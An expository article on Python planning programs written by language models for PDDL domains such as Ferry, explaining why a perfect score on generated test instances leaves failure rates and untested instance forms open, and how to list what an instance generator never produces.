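# Why Passing Every Generated Test Does Not Show That an LLM-Written Program Is General, and How to Find Where It Fails

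## Planning programs written by language models and the instances they are tested on

Automated planning is the study of how a computer can find a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. For example, the computer might work out which truck should carry which parcel, or in what order a robot should fetch things. A classical planner searches through possible sequences of actions until it finds one that works, and starts from scratch on each new problem. Since 2023, researchers have also used a large language model (LLM), a system such as GPT-4 that produces text and code, to write one short Python program for a whole family of problems. The program is then run on each problem without further calls to the model.

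Researchers usually judge a planning program written by a language model by running it on dozens or hundreds of problems, many of which another program has generated at random. The best programs solve all of them, but this does not show that they would solve every problem of the same kind. This section explains how researchers write planning problems down, how the model produces its program, and what the score counts.

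### The Ferry domain and one small instance

The common notation for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from a 1998 planning competition. The original manual, *PDDL*, describes the language as intended to express the "physics" of a domain. The domain contains the rules shared by all its problems. An instance is one of those problems and consists of some objects, an initial state and a goal.

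Ferry is one of the simplest domains in regular use. A ferry moves cars between locations, one car at a time, and can sail directly between any two locations. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) prints the full domain file, which has seven predicates and three actions. A predicate is a property or relation with blanks for objects. Filling the blanks gives an atom, such as `(at c0 l1)`, which means that car c0 is at location l1. Three predicates never change during a plan: `car` and `location` mark what an object is, and `not-eq` marks two locations as different. The other four describe the situation. `at-ferry` gives the ferry's location, `at` gives a car's location, `on` marks the car aboard, and `empty-ferry` holds when no car is aboard.

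A state is the set of atoms that are true at a given moment, and any atom not in the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the atoms it makes true or false.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| sail from A to B | ferry at A; A and B are different locations | ferry at B | ferry at A |
| board car C at A | C at A; ferry at A; ferry empty | C on the ferry | C at A; ferry empty |
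| debark car C at A | C on the ferry; ferry at A | C at A; ferry empty | C on the ferry |

If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, the next state is *s′* = (*s* \ Eff⁻(*a*)) ∪ Eff⁺(*a*), which removes the atoms the action makes false and then adds the ones it makes true. The ferry can carry only one car because `board` requires `empty-ferry` to be true and then deletes it. This limit does not appear in the file as a number.

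Here is an instance with three locations and two cars.

```
(:objects l0 l1 l2 c0 c1)
(:init (location l0) (location l1) (location l2)
       (car c0) (car c1)
       (not-eq l0 l1) (not-eq l1 l0) (not-eq l0 l2)
       (not-eq l2 l0) (not-eq l1 l2) (not-eq l2 l1)
       (at-ferry l0) (empty-ferry)
       (at c0 l1) (at c1 l2))
(:goal (and (at c0 l2) (at c1 l0)))
```

Car c0 has to get from l1 to l2, and c1 from l2 to l0. The goal contains no atom about the ferry, so the ferry may end up anywhere. A plan is a sequence of actions, and seven actions are enough to reach this goal.

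| Step | Action | Ferry | c0 | c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | at l0, empty | l1 | l2 |
| 1 | `(sail l0 l1)` | at l1, empty | l1 | l2 |
| 2 | `(board c0 l1)` | at l1, full | aboard | l2 |
| 3 | `(sail l1 l2)` | at l2, full | aboard | l2 |
| 4 | `(debark c0 l2)` | at l2, empty | l2 | l2 |
| 5 | `(board c1 l2)` | at l2, full | l2 | aboard |
| 6 | `(sail l2 l0)` | at l0, full | l2 | aboard |
| 7 | `(debark c1 l0)` | at l0, empty | l2 | l0 |

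Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, and the usual tool for it is VAL. Starting from the initial state, VAL checks that each action's preconditions hold when the action comes up, applies its effects, and at the end checks that every part of the goal is true. If steps 4 and 5 above are swapped, VAL rejects the plan because c1 cannot board while c0 is still on the ferry. If step 7 is dropped, every action is still executable, but VAL rejects the plan because c1 never gets ashore. A valid plan can include pointless detours, since validity does not depend on length. The result applies to one plan for one instance, regardless of whether a search, a person or a Python program produced the plan.

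### One program for every instance

A generalised plan is a program that takes an instance and returns a plan, and is intended to work for every instance in some set. Definitions differ mostly in how they specify that set. In *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025), the program comes from the domain and a finite collection of training problems. It must return a valid plan for every solvable problem in a test collection that may be infinite, and recognise the unsolvable ones. Murray and colleagues ask only for valid plans on a finite set of instances that share a domain. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, start from a probability distribution over instances and score the program on a sample from it. A program can meet the finite definition by passing a test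 on every instance in the set, but testing every instance is impossible when the set is infinite.

For Ferry, such a program can be a simple loop over the cars. The ferry sails to each car, boards it, sails to its destination and debarks it. This takes at most four actions per car, and the same loop works for a thousand cars.

The main attraction of a generalised plan is that users pay for the LLM once per domain rather than for every instance. If an LLM writes plans directly, each instance needs a new query, the output grows with the length of the plan, and a large enough instance overflows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Silver and colleagues add that people can inspect and validate a program before they rely on it.

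Generating these programs takes little money or time. Murray and colleagues, who use an LLM to evolve programs in search of shorter plans, spent $1.62 and about ten minutes generating their Ferry program, which then took 0.19 seconds per instance. Fast Downward, a leading search-based planner, averaged 111 seconds on the same instances with a half-hour limit, so the program takes less total time, including generation, from the sixth instance on. This comparison somewhat favors the program, because the planner ran in a mode that keeps looking for better plans after finding one. With a five-minute limit, the planner averaged 19 seconds and still solved every instance, which raises the break-even point to about 33 instances, still few for anyone who regularly has Ferry problems to solve.

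Some domains have no simple program of this kind. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones around a warehouse, one push into a corner can make the goal unreachable. When Murray and colleagues tried their method on Sokoban, the LLM wrote a search algorithm instead, and it solved none of the instances.

### How Silver and colleagues get a program out of a language model

Computer scientists were looking for generalised plans long before LLMs existed. They represented these plans as finite-state machines, ordered lists of rules, or programs in small special-purpose languages. Silver and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 could write such plans in ordinary Python, and most later work with LLMs builds on their procedure.

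The method begins with three prompts. The first contains the PDDL domain and two example instances, and asks for a short summary of the domain in words. Large examples are trimmed to ten objects of each type and ten atoms of each predicate, on the assumption that the model needs only the gist. The second prompt says that a simple strategy solves all problems in the domain without search, and asks for that strategy. In early trials without the remark about search, GPT-4 often proposed a search-based planner, which is what usually accompanies PDDL in its training data. The third prompt asks for the strategy as a Python function, `get_plan(objects, init, goal)`, that returns a list of actions.

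The Ferry function that GPT-4 wrote is about as short as the strategy above suggests. It finds the ferry's location in the initial atoms and loops over the cars. For each car, it looks up the starting place in the initial state and the destination in the goal, sails to the start unless the ferry is already there, boards the car, sails to the destination if necessary, and debarks the car. On the small instance, it reproduces the seven-step plan if c0 comes first in the loop. If c1 comes first, the ferry has to sail to l2, back to l0, then to l1 and l2, which makes eight actions including boarding and debarking. Both plans are valid, and the program can return either one for the same instance because the objects arrive as a Python set, which has no fixed order. The program also boards and immediately debarks any car that is already at its destination, which is wasteful but harmless.

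First drafts often fail, so a debugging loop follows. The researchers run the function on a few small instances, the debugging tasks (they call them training tasks; for Ferry there were ten, with 13 to 20 objects each). When one fails, the model receives the task and one of four kinds of feedback:

- If the function crashes, the feedback is Python's error report, with the line at fault.
- If it runs for more than 30 seconds, the model learns where the program was when time ran out, with a hint that a loop may never end.
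- If the output is malformed, for instance because an action lacks its brackets or names an object that does not exist, the feedback points out the fault and lists the valid actions.
- If the output is well formed but VAL rejects it as a plan, the model gets VAL's repair advice, such as an atom that would have had to be true at step 3.

The model then corrects the code, and the cycle repeats up to four times. If the last version still fails, the researchers evaluate it anyway. On Ferry, the average share of evaluation tasks solved was 26% without this loop and 80% with it. Across the seven domains, 40% of the errors were crashes, 34% were invalid plans, 13% were malformed output and 13% were timeouts.

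According to their analysis, only the two instances in the opening prompt influenced the program in the great majority of successful trials, because it passed the remaining debugging tasks without producing any feedback. A program that solved every evaluation task was therefore typically based on just the domain file and two small examples. This suggests that GPT-4 is good at picking up patterns, but it also means that the program may rely on anything those two examples had in common.

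### What Stein and colleagues added

In that procedure, the model turns the strategy directly into code, so if the strategy is wrong, the debugging loop has to correct it by changing the Python. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, therefore have the model first write the strategy as pseudocode, which consists of numbered steps in plain words with explicit loops and conditions. They test this pseudocode before the model writes any Python.

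Pseudocode does not run, so the test is indirect. The researchers give the model the pseudocode and one debugging task, described in English, and ask it to write out the plan that follows from the pseudocode. VAL then checks the plan. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes move packages between cities, an early version of the pseudocode did not unload a package from the truck before loading it onto the plane. The model's plan also omitted this step, VAL found the unmet precondition, and the model added the step.

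The check is noisy. As Stein and colleagues point out, the model may produce a wrong plan even when the strategy is sound. Presumably it can also use its own common sense to fill a gap in a poor strategy, leaving the gap uncorrected. VAL's reports on the plan itself are always correct, though, and the researchers allow up to five revisions, then keep the pseudocode that led to correct plans on the most debugging tasks.

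They also add a reflection step before every correction of pseudocode or Python. The model must identify which part caused the failure and explain why it is inadequate before rewriting it. During Python debugging, they also give it the tasks that the current version solves, along with the correct outputs.

The remaining change is to have the LLM write several programs. Stein and colleagues get different code by shuffling the order of the objects and goal atoms in the example they show the model, rather than by raising the randomness of its output, a common way to get variety. One of their two main settings allows five initial programs with up to three corrections each, for at most 20 programs; the other allows three initial programs with up to six corrections each, for at most 21. The process stops as soon as a program solves all the debugging tasks. If none does, they keep the program that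 solves the most, choosing the later version if there is a tie.

Each domain has six debugging tasks, and the researchers use the same six to test the pseudocode, guide corrections to the code and select the final program. These tasks are deliberately small. In Ferry they average 8 objects and have shortest plans of about 7 actions, much like the instance above, while the evaluation tasks average 45 objects and have up to 116. Success on the evaluation tasks is therefore good evidence that a program can handle larger tasks, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of variation, because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool.

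They ran this procedure on 17 domains with four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. With DeepSeek, the programs for all 17 domains cost about $5.50 in total. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to write the generalised plans in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check proofs about a program.

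### Where the test instances come from and what coverage counts

Large sets of Ferry instances come from an instance generator, a program that produces instances, usually at random and to a requested size. *PDDL Generators*, by Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann, collects generators for some sixty domains, several of which have supplied problems for the International Planning Competition. The Ferry generator takes the number of locations and the number of cars, then chooses each car's starting place and destination at random. Stein and colleagues used it to add to a pool of Ferry instances from earlier studies.

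A generator also implicitly defines what counts as a Ferry problem. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) explains that PDDL has no way to state which instances belong to a domain, so the limits are set in the generator's code. For example, the ferry always starts empty, although nothing in the domain file requires it.

The instances that researchers hold back for the final test are the evaluation tasks, and the score on them is coverage:

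coverage = 100 × (evaluation tasks solved) ÷ (all evaluation tasks)

A task counts as solved if the program returns a plan within the time limit and the validator accepts it. Silver and colleagues allow 30 seconds and use 30 evaluation tasks per domain in each of ten repetitions. Stein and colleagues allow 45 seconds. They also run each task with its objects and atoms in four random orders and count it as solved only if all four plans are valid. A program's output can depend on this order, as it did with the seven- and eight-step Ferry plans, so the repeated runs catch programs that succeed only because of a lucky ordering. In software engineering, "coverage" means the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes, which can be high even when the share of tasks solved is low.

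Published coverage figures are also either an average over several runs or the result of the best run. Stein and colleagues report both, repeating the whole procedure three times per domain and choosing the best run by its score on the evaluation tasks themselves. In Spanner, where a man walks down a one-way path collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the end, GPT-4o's best run under the five-start setting reached 100%, but the average was 33%. The average better indicates what a fresh attempt would produce, while the best run is evidence about one particular program, which someone can then inspect.

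## What a perfect score establishes and what it leaves open

The best configuration of Stein and colleagues' procedure averaged 82% coverage over the 17 domains. Each domain counts equally in this average, whether it has 25 evaluation tasks or 275.

Perfect scores are common. With five initial programs, DeepSeek produced at least one program that solved every evaluation task in 14 of the 17 domains, and GPT-4o did so in 12. A search-based planner still does better on this measure. The one Stein and colleagues ran, which accepts any valid plan regardless of length, solved 98% of the tasks on average with half an hour for each. The Python programs are faster (DeepSeek's best ones need a little over a third of the planner's time on average), but the planner can in principle handle any instance that the domain file allows, and a program can replace it only if it can do the same.

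### Good programs from an unreliable procedure

In Satellite, satellites have to switch on and calibrate their instruments, turn towards targets and take images. GPT-4o's three runs with five initial programs averaged about 70% on these tasks, and the best run reached 100%, so the other two averaged only about 55%. In Spanner, the average was 33% and the best run solved every task, so the other two must have solved none. In Hiking, Transport and Visitall, too, only one of the three runs produced a perfect program.

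Three runs are too few to tell how often the procedure produces a program that passes. If one of the three runs succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of success is about 1% to 91%. Even in Ferry, where all three GPT-4o runs were perfect, a procedure that succeeds only 37% of the time would still get three perfect runs one time in twenty.

Failed runs may not matter much to a user, because runs are cheap and anyone can repeat the procedure until a program passes every test, then keep that program. The user then needs to know how much they can infer about the program from its passing those tests.

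### What n passes say about the failure rate

Suppose first that the evaluation tasks are independent random draws from the instance generator, and that the program fails on any such draw with probability *p*. Coverage is then an estimate of 1 − *p*, and it needs an error bar because it comes from a sample.

The usual error bar is useless for a perfect score because it is based on the standard error √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*), which is zero when the observed success rate *c* is 1, whatever the number of tasks *n*. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises the use of this formula for small test sets in general. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

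An exact bound is easy to work out. A program with failure rate *p* passes all *n* tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in medicine, where a trial may find no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends the rule only for samples above 30, and some planning domains have fewer tasks than that.

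| Domain | Evaluation tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 25 | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Hiking | 28 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Delivery | 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| Transport | 53 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Logistics | 178 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Ferry | 275 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The task counts come from Stein and colleagues, who do not say whether the counts include the six debugging tasks. For Satellite, we can tell from the best-run scores, which are all multiples of 4%. This fits 25 evaluation tasks but not 19.

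A Satellite program could fail on one in nine of the generator's instances and still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. The upper bound on the failure rate depends slightly on the method. The standard two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between both ends, gives 13.7%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gives 10.9%, which is what the original method would give with one more passed test.

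Software engineers have used this arithmetic for decades. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the shutdown software of a nuclear reactor, which was supposed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 tests without a failure. At the more usual 95%, it takes about 3,000, more than ten times the size of the largest planning test set.

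### Why benchmark tasks are not independent draws

Littlewood and Wright call independence an idealisation, but a reasonable one for the reactor, because emergencies that require a shutdown happen far apart in time. The utility company also had a simulator that the parties accepted as representative of real demands. Planning benchmarks have no comparable reason to assume independence and no simulator accepted as representative.

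Stein and colleagues took their Ferry tasks from two earlier studies and a generator, and their Logistics tasks from an earlier study and the 1998 and 2000 planning competitions. Because the tasks do not come from a single distribution, it is not clear which distribution the 1.1% for Ferry refers to. The researchers also picked the debugging tasks from among the smallest tasks and used the rest for evaluation, so the evaluation set is skewed slightly towards larger instances.

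Tasks can also resemble each other. Bowyer and colleagues discuss reading tests with several questions about the same passage, where a model that misunderstands the passage gets several answers wrong at once. Planning tasks made with the same generator settings may be related in the same way. In the extreme case, if 25 tasks fell into five groups and a program always passed or failed a whole group, the 25 passes would count as only five, and the upper bound would be 45% instead of 11.3%. Real tasks are unlikely to be that similar, but nobody has measured how similar they are. Running each task in four different orders adds no new instances, so the sample is still 25 tasks rather than 100.

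The bounds in the table are best read as what a perfect score would show under good conditions. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that use information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the software. Using them requires specifying that distribution, which is hard for a mixed collection of old benchmarks.

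### Choosing the best of many programs

The debugging tasks have a further weakness as evidence, because the procedure uses them to choose the program. Littlewood and Wright point out that a faulty system will eventually pass a test if its owners may keep repeating the test.

As an illustration, take a program that solves 70% of the instances from which the debugging tasks come, roughly GPT-4o's average in Satellite. It passes six such tasks with probability 0.7⁶ = 0.118. If the procedure writes 20 programs of this quality and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of them passes all six is

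1 − (1 − 0.118)²⁰ = 0.92

A user who looked only at the six debugging tasks would then nearly always receive a program that passed all of them but had a 30% failure rate. The actual programs are not independent, since all of them implement the same pseudocode and most are corrections of earlier ones, and this makes a lucky pass somewhat less likely. But the model makes each correction in response to a failure on one of the six tasks, so a program can more easily come to pass them without becoming more general.

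Littlewood and Wright suggest stricter testing after a failure. Under their Bayesian rule, the reactor software initially needs 4,602 clean tests. If it fails on test 1,000 and the engineers repair it, it then needs another 5,635 clean tests, because an early failure is a sign of poor quality overall. By contrast, a planning program that fails a debugging task only has to pass the same six tasks after it is corrected.

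The evaluation tasks are a much better check because they play no part in writing the program. A program that solves 70% of instances would pass all 25 tasks only about once in 7,500 attempts. But researchers introduce selection again when they use the evaluation scores to choose the best of three runs. If three independent programs all have failure rate *p*, the probability that at least one passes all 25 tasks is 1 − [1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵]³, which drops to 5% only at *p* = 15.0%. For the one perfect GPT-4o program in Satellite, 15.0% is therefore a fairer upper bound on the failure rate than 11.3%. In Ferry, every run was perfect, so the perfect score did not depend on choosing the best run.

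### Instances outside the generator

More tests would shrink all of these bounds, and tests are almost free once there is a generator. But they only ever concern instances that the generator can produce. Let *w* be the share of instances in the program's intended use that the generator cannot produce, *c*_in the program's success rate on the others, and *c*_out its success rate on those the generator cannot produce. The overall success rate is

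(1 − *w*) · *c*_in + *w* · *c*_out

Tests from the generator provide evidence only about *c*_in. The probability of each possible test result does not depend on *c*_out, so no number of tests can favor one value of *c*_out over another. If *c*_in = 1, *c*_out = 0 and *w* = 0.1, the program passes every test the generator produces but succeeds on 90% of the instances it is given in use.

With *w* = 0.1 and 25 passes, the guaranteed part of the success rate is 0.9 × 88.7%, or about 80%. Ten thousand passes would raise this to almost 90%, but no number of passes could raise it above 90%. The remaining ten percentage points depend entirely on *c*_out.

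The size of *w* depends on how the program is used. It is zero for someone who only wants to solve benchmark instances, but it can be large even when the objects and goals are ordinary. Suppose a ferry operator needs a new plan because something has interrupted the old one. The seven-step Ferry plan in the previous section passes through seven states before the goal, counting the initial state, and a car is aboard in four of them. The generator always starts with an empty ferry, so if the interruption is equally likely in each of the seven states, *w* is 4/7, or 57%. A program that solves every generated instance but none with a car aboard would succeed in only three cases out of seven.

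*c*_out is not always zero, because code that a model wrote for one kind of instance often works for others. By reading the programs, Stein and colleagues found both successes and failures on instances the generators do not produce. Müller and colleagues measured one of the failures, a large drop in coverage in Satellite when instruments are already switched on at the start. The test score was perfect in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the successes from the failures.

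A subtler problem with *c*_in is that a generator may rarely produce a kind of instance that users often meet. Müller and colleagues observe that the competition generator for Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks, favors instances with few towers. If a program fails on instances with many towers, its coverage under this generator will overestimate its success for a user who has many towers. The 95% bound does not protect against this, because a failure rate of 1% under one distribution can be 50% under another. The problem disappears only if the program solves every instance that the generator can produce, however rare. After reading the programs with perfect coverage, Stein and colleagues concluded that these programs do solve every such instance, which is a stronger result than any bound from 25 or 275 tests. In their later paper on machine-checked proofs, they therefore treat perfect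 coverage as evidence about the test tasks only, and rely on analysis or proof to establish completeness, which means solving every instance in a stated set.

### Larger instances and different instances

The evaluation tasks are a good test of whether a program works on larger problems. In Logistics, the debugging tasks average 12 objects, while the evaluation tasks average 54 and go up to 438. In Satellite, the average rises from 8 to 31, with a maximum of 110. In Visitall, where a robot has to visit cells of a grid, the debugging tasks average 6 objects and the largest evaluation task has 324. A program that had only fitted its plans to the small examples would fail on these larger tasks.

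This is less true of Hiking, where the debugging tasks already average 97 objects. The evaluation tasks average 108, and the largest has 121, so a perfect score there is little evidence of how a program would handle much larger grids.

Generating new instances at each size tests how well a program handles growth more thoroughly than a fixed benchmark does. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that choose one action at a time, and found large gaps between the sizes of competition instances. At most of the sizes included, a Blocksworld network appeared to solve either everything or nothing. For each number of objects, the researchers therefore worked out which generator settings produce that number, picked among those settings at random, and kept generating instances until the estimated success rate was precise enough. These tests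 showed that the same network's success rate declined gradually with size, which the competition results had not shown. The method would work just as well for a Python program, and it avoids both the size gaps and the mixed sources of the usual test sets.

It still uses the same generator, so it varies the size of the instances but not their form. An instance's form is which kinds of atoms appear in its initial state and goal, and how they fit together. For example, form includes whether a car starts on land or aboard the ferry, and whether the goal mentions only cars or also the ferry.

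The difference matters because the Ferry program handles the first car and the thousandth with the same few lines, so an instance with a thousand cars runs the same code as a small one, only more often. Large instances can still expose a slow search or a loop that never ends. But a car that starts aboard has no `at` atom in the initial state, so the program needs separate code to handle it, and instances with every car on land never run that code, however many cars they have. Adding `(on c0)` to the small instance from the previous section and removing `(at c0 l1)` and `(empty-ferry)` makes c0 start on the ferry. The changed instance still has five objects, but the Ferry generator will not produce it at any size.

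## List what the generator never produces

It is easy to notice that the generator never produces a car that starts aboard the ferry, because Ferry has only seven predicates. Larger domains have more gaps, and most of them are harder to see. Finding them requires listing every way in which the generator's instances are more alike than the domain file requires. This list can be made without looking at any program, and it applies to every program tested with that generator.

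### What the domain file leaves open

A PDDL domain file admits any instance file that uses the right predicates. *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains* (Grundke, Röger and Helmert, 2024) calls this an overapproximation, because the domain file admits all the intended instances and many unintended ones. In Blocksworld, for example, it allows block a to rest on block b while b rests on a. People exclude such instances in prose descriptions or by convention.

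The limits of a generator are easy to miss because often no line of its code states them. A Ferry generator that always prints `(empty-ferry)` never produces an instance that starts with a car aboard, even though no line forbids it. Müller and colleagues complain that this has long made it hard to tell how a domain is defined. To make a precise claim about a domain, researchers have had to restrict it to the instances that a named generator can produce.

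### Legality constraints and subset constraints

Müller and colleagues divide the missing conditions into two groups. Legality constraints exclude instances that make no sense, such as one with a truck in two places at once. Subset constraints select some of the sensible instances, such as those whose goals give locations for packages but not for trucks. They describe the distinction as purely conceptual, since both are conditions on initial states and goals, but also as practical, because a domain needs its legality constraints written only once, while the subset changes with the purpose.

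The distinction also matters when looking for failures. If a program crashes because a truck is in two places, the instance is invalid, but if it crashes because the goal mentions a truck, the program may have a bug.

It can be hard to tell whether a condition is a legality constraint or a subset constraint. Grundke and colleagues' legality rules for Blocksworld require the hand to be empty at the start, although every plan that moves a block has the hand holding one at some point. Müller and colleagues describe Ferry as starting with an empty ferry, but they deliberately generate Satellite instances in which the satellites have already given their power to an instrument. One way to decide is to ask whether an ordinary plan passes through the state that the condition rules out. In Ferry, a car is aboard after the first `board` action, so a state with a car aboard makes sense, and the rule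 against starting there is a subset constraint. In Blocksworld, no sequence of actions from a sensible state puts a block on itself, so the rule against that is a legality constraint.

This test does not help with facts that no action changes, such as which roads exist. For those, one has to judge whether a real map could have that layout. Solvability also needs a separate check, because a state can make sense and still be unsolvable. In Spanner, for example, the man cannot go back for spanners he has walked past.

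Subset constraints can be written as logical formulas. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*, give one for Blocksworld instances in which all blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. In ordinary logical notation it is:

```
∀b on-table_I(b)  ∧  ∃t ( clear_G(t) ∧ ∀u ( clear_G(u) → u = t ) )
```

| Part | Meaning |
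|---|---|
| `∀b` | for every block b |
| `on-table_I(b)` | b is on the table in the initial state (I) |
| `∧` | and |
| `∃t` | there is a block t such that |
| `clear_G(t)` | t is clear in the goal (G), meaning that no block lies on it |
| `∀u ( clear_G(u) → u = t )` | any block u that is clear in the goal is t itself |

The second half requires exactly one clear block in the goal. Every tower has one clear block, the one on top, so one clear block means one tower. This relies on the legality constraints, because the number of clear blocks would not match the number of towers if the goal had blocks stacked in a circle.

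Whether a goal satisfies the formula also depends on how one treats atoms that the goal does not mention. An atom missing from the initial state is false, but one missing from the goal is unspecified. The Blocksworld generators that Seipp and colleagues collected keep only the `on` atoms in the goal, so their goals never mention `clear`. If unmentioned atoms count as false, no such goal satisfies the formula, even when it describes a single tower. If they may take either value, a goal with two towers can satisfy it. The safest list of restrictions therefore records which atoms appear in the goal, rather than which will be true at the end.

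### Getting the restrictions out of a generator

The most systematic method is to check what the generator does with each predicate, first in the initial state and then in the goal. For the Ferry generator, the answers fit in a small table.

| Predicate | In the initial state | In the goal |
|---|---|---|
| `car`, `location` | mark what each object is | never |
| `not-eq` | true for every two different locations | never |
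| `at-ferry` | true for one location | never |
| `at` | one location for every car | one location for every car |
| `on` | never | never |
| `empty-ferry` | always | never |

Some of these entries are common sense, such as the ferry being in one place, but the others restrict which instances the generator produces. In their main text, Stein and colleagues name two restrictions for Ferry: no car starts aboard, and the goal does not include the ferry's location. In their appendix, they add that no goal requires a car to be on the ferry. The table also shows a restriction they do not single out: every car has a destination. An instance in which some car may end up anywhere is ordinary, but this generator never produces one.

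If the code is hard to read, a reasonable start is to generate a few hundred instances and count the atoms of each predicate in the initial states and goals, as Müller and colleagues do when they measure how varied a generator's output is. A count that is always zero, or always equal to the number of cars, suggests a restriction. One still has to confirm it in the code, because 300 instances without a given atom show only that the atom probably appears in less than 1% of the generator's output. Counting also misses relations between atoms. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the goal sends all the balls it mentions to the same room, which a count of goal atoms does not reveal.

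Other domains raise questions that Ferry does not:

- Where does the agent start? The robot in Gripper always starts in `room-0`.
- Do object names carry information? In Miconic, a domain about lifts, floors have names like `f1-b0`, which include the building.
- Which places connect? Every Hiking instance has a trail without water from the start to the target.
- What numbers can occur? Trucks in Transport have room for at least two packages, and the Blocksworld generators stop at 200 blocks unless someone changes a setting and recompiles them.

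The next table lists the restrictions for five domains, based mainly on Stein and colleagues' descriptions of the generators. The details about Satellite's instruments come from Müller and colleagues, who describe the version from the 2023 planning competition.

| Domain | Initial state | Goal | Names, connections and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery (newspapers) | The deliverer starts at the home base, where all the papers are | Every location that wants a paper has one; nothing about the deliverer's position | The home base is always `location-0` |
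| Ferry | The ferry is empty and every car is on land | A location for every car, possibly the one it is already at; nothing about the ferry, and no car aboard | The ferry can sail directly between any two locations |
| Logistics | Every package is at a location, none in a vehicle; aeroplanes are at airports | A location for every package, possibly the one it is already at; no vehicle positions, and no package inside a vehicle | All cities have the same number of locations and one airport each; there are at least as many trucks as cities |
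| Spanner | The man is at the first location (the shed), and all the nuts are loose and at the last (the gate) | Every nut is tight; nothing about the man's position | The locations form a one-way path from shed to gate |
| Satellite | Every satellite has power available, so no instrument is on | Images of certain targets and, in some instances, directions in which satellites must point | Every satellite has at least one instrument, and at least one instrument supports each mode |

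A list made for one generator may be wrong for another generator of the same domain. The Ferry generator that Stein and colleagues describe can start a car at its destination. The 2023 competition's version of Ferry requires a car's start and destination to differ, so anyone who tests with those instances has one more restriction to list.

The list should also include instances that the generator could produce but in practice never will. If a generator places 20 cars independently and uniformly among ten locations, the probability that they all start in the same place is 10 × (1/10)²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁹. A random test set will almost certainly omit this case, even though all the cars at a port could plausibly be waiting at one terminal.

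### Writing the list so that a computer can check it

A list in plain sentences is enough for examining a single program. A formal version is useful when a computer has to check or generate instances, and researchers have tried several ways of writing one. Haslum and Scholz proposed a language for stating conditions on instances in 2003, but according to Müller and colleagues the planning community never adopted it. *Exploring Instance Generation for Automated Planning* (2020) adds conditions to the domain for a constraint solver to satisfy. *NeSIG* (2023) trains neural networks to build instances step by step, while rules supplied by the user check that the initial state stays legal. It produces much harder problems than handwritten generators do, but hard problems of the usual form do not cover the cases on the list.

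Grundke and colleagues use axioms, a part of PDDL that already existed for deriving some facts from others. To exclude circular towers in Blocksworld, they first define what it means for one block to be somewhere above another:

`above(a, b) ← on(a, b) ∨ ∃c ( on(a, c) ∧ above(c, b) )`

Block a is above b if it lies directly on b or on some block c that is above b. A second axiom makes an instance illegal if any block is above itself. The definition must be recursive because a circle of blocks can have any length, and a formula that listed the cases one by one would only cover circles up to some fixed length.

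Axioms apply only to states, so to restrict goals as well, Grundke and colleagues copy the goal into the initial state under new names. If the goal contains `on(a, b)`, the initial state gets an extra atom, which we can write as `on_goal(a, b)`. Every instance then has the same general goal, which is that `on(x, y)` must hold whenever `on_goal(x, y)` holds. Other axioms can then constrain the `on_goal` atoms, for instance by requiring them to form a single tower.

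If the objects are also given an arbitrary order, these axioms can express every condition that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such condition is solvability in Transport, where each package needs a truck with some capacity that can reach both its starting place and its destination. The competition's Sokoban generator produces only solvable instances, but this result doesn't cover that condition, because nobody knows a polynomial-time method for checking it.

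*Domain-Independent Instance Generation for Classical Planning* (Grundke, Helmert and Röger, 2025) turns the axioms into an instance generator using answer set programming, in which a solver looks for sets of atoms that satisfy a list of rules. Some rules let the solver make any atom of the initial state true or false. The translated axioms determine whether the resulting state is legal, and a final rule rejects it if it is not, so each remaining solution is a legal instance. The method first reached its half-hour limit at 27 blocks, while the competition's hardest instances have up to 500. Within the sizes it can handle, the method is useful for compiling a list because it produces only instances that the written conditions allow, and potentially all of them. If those conditions omit the requirement that each block rest on something, the output can include floating blocks.

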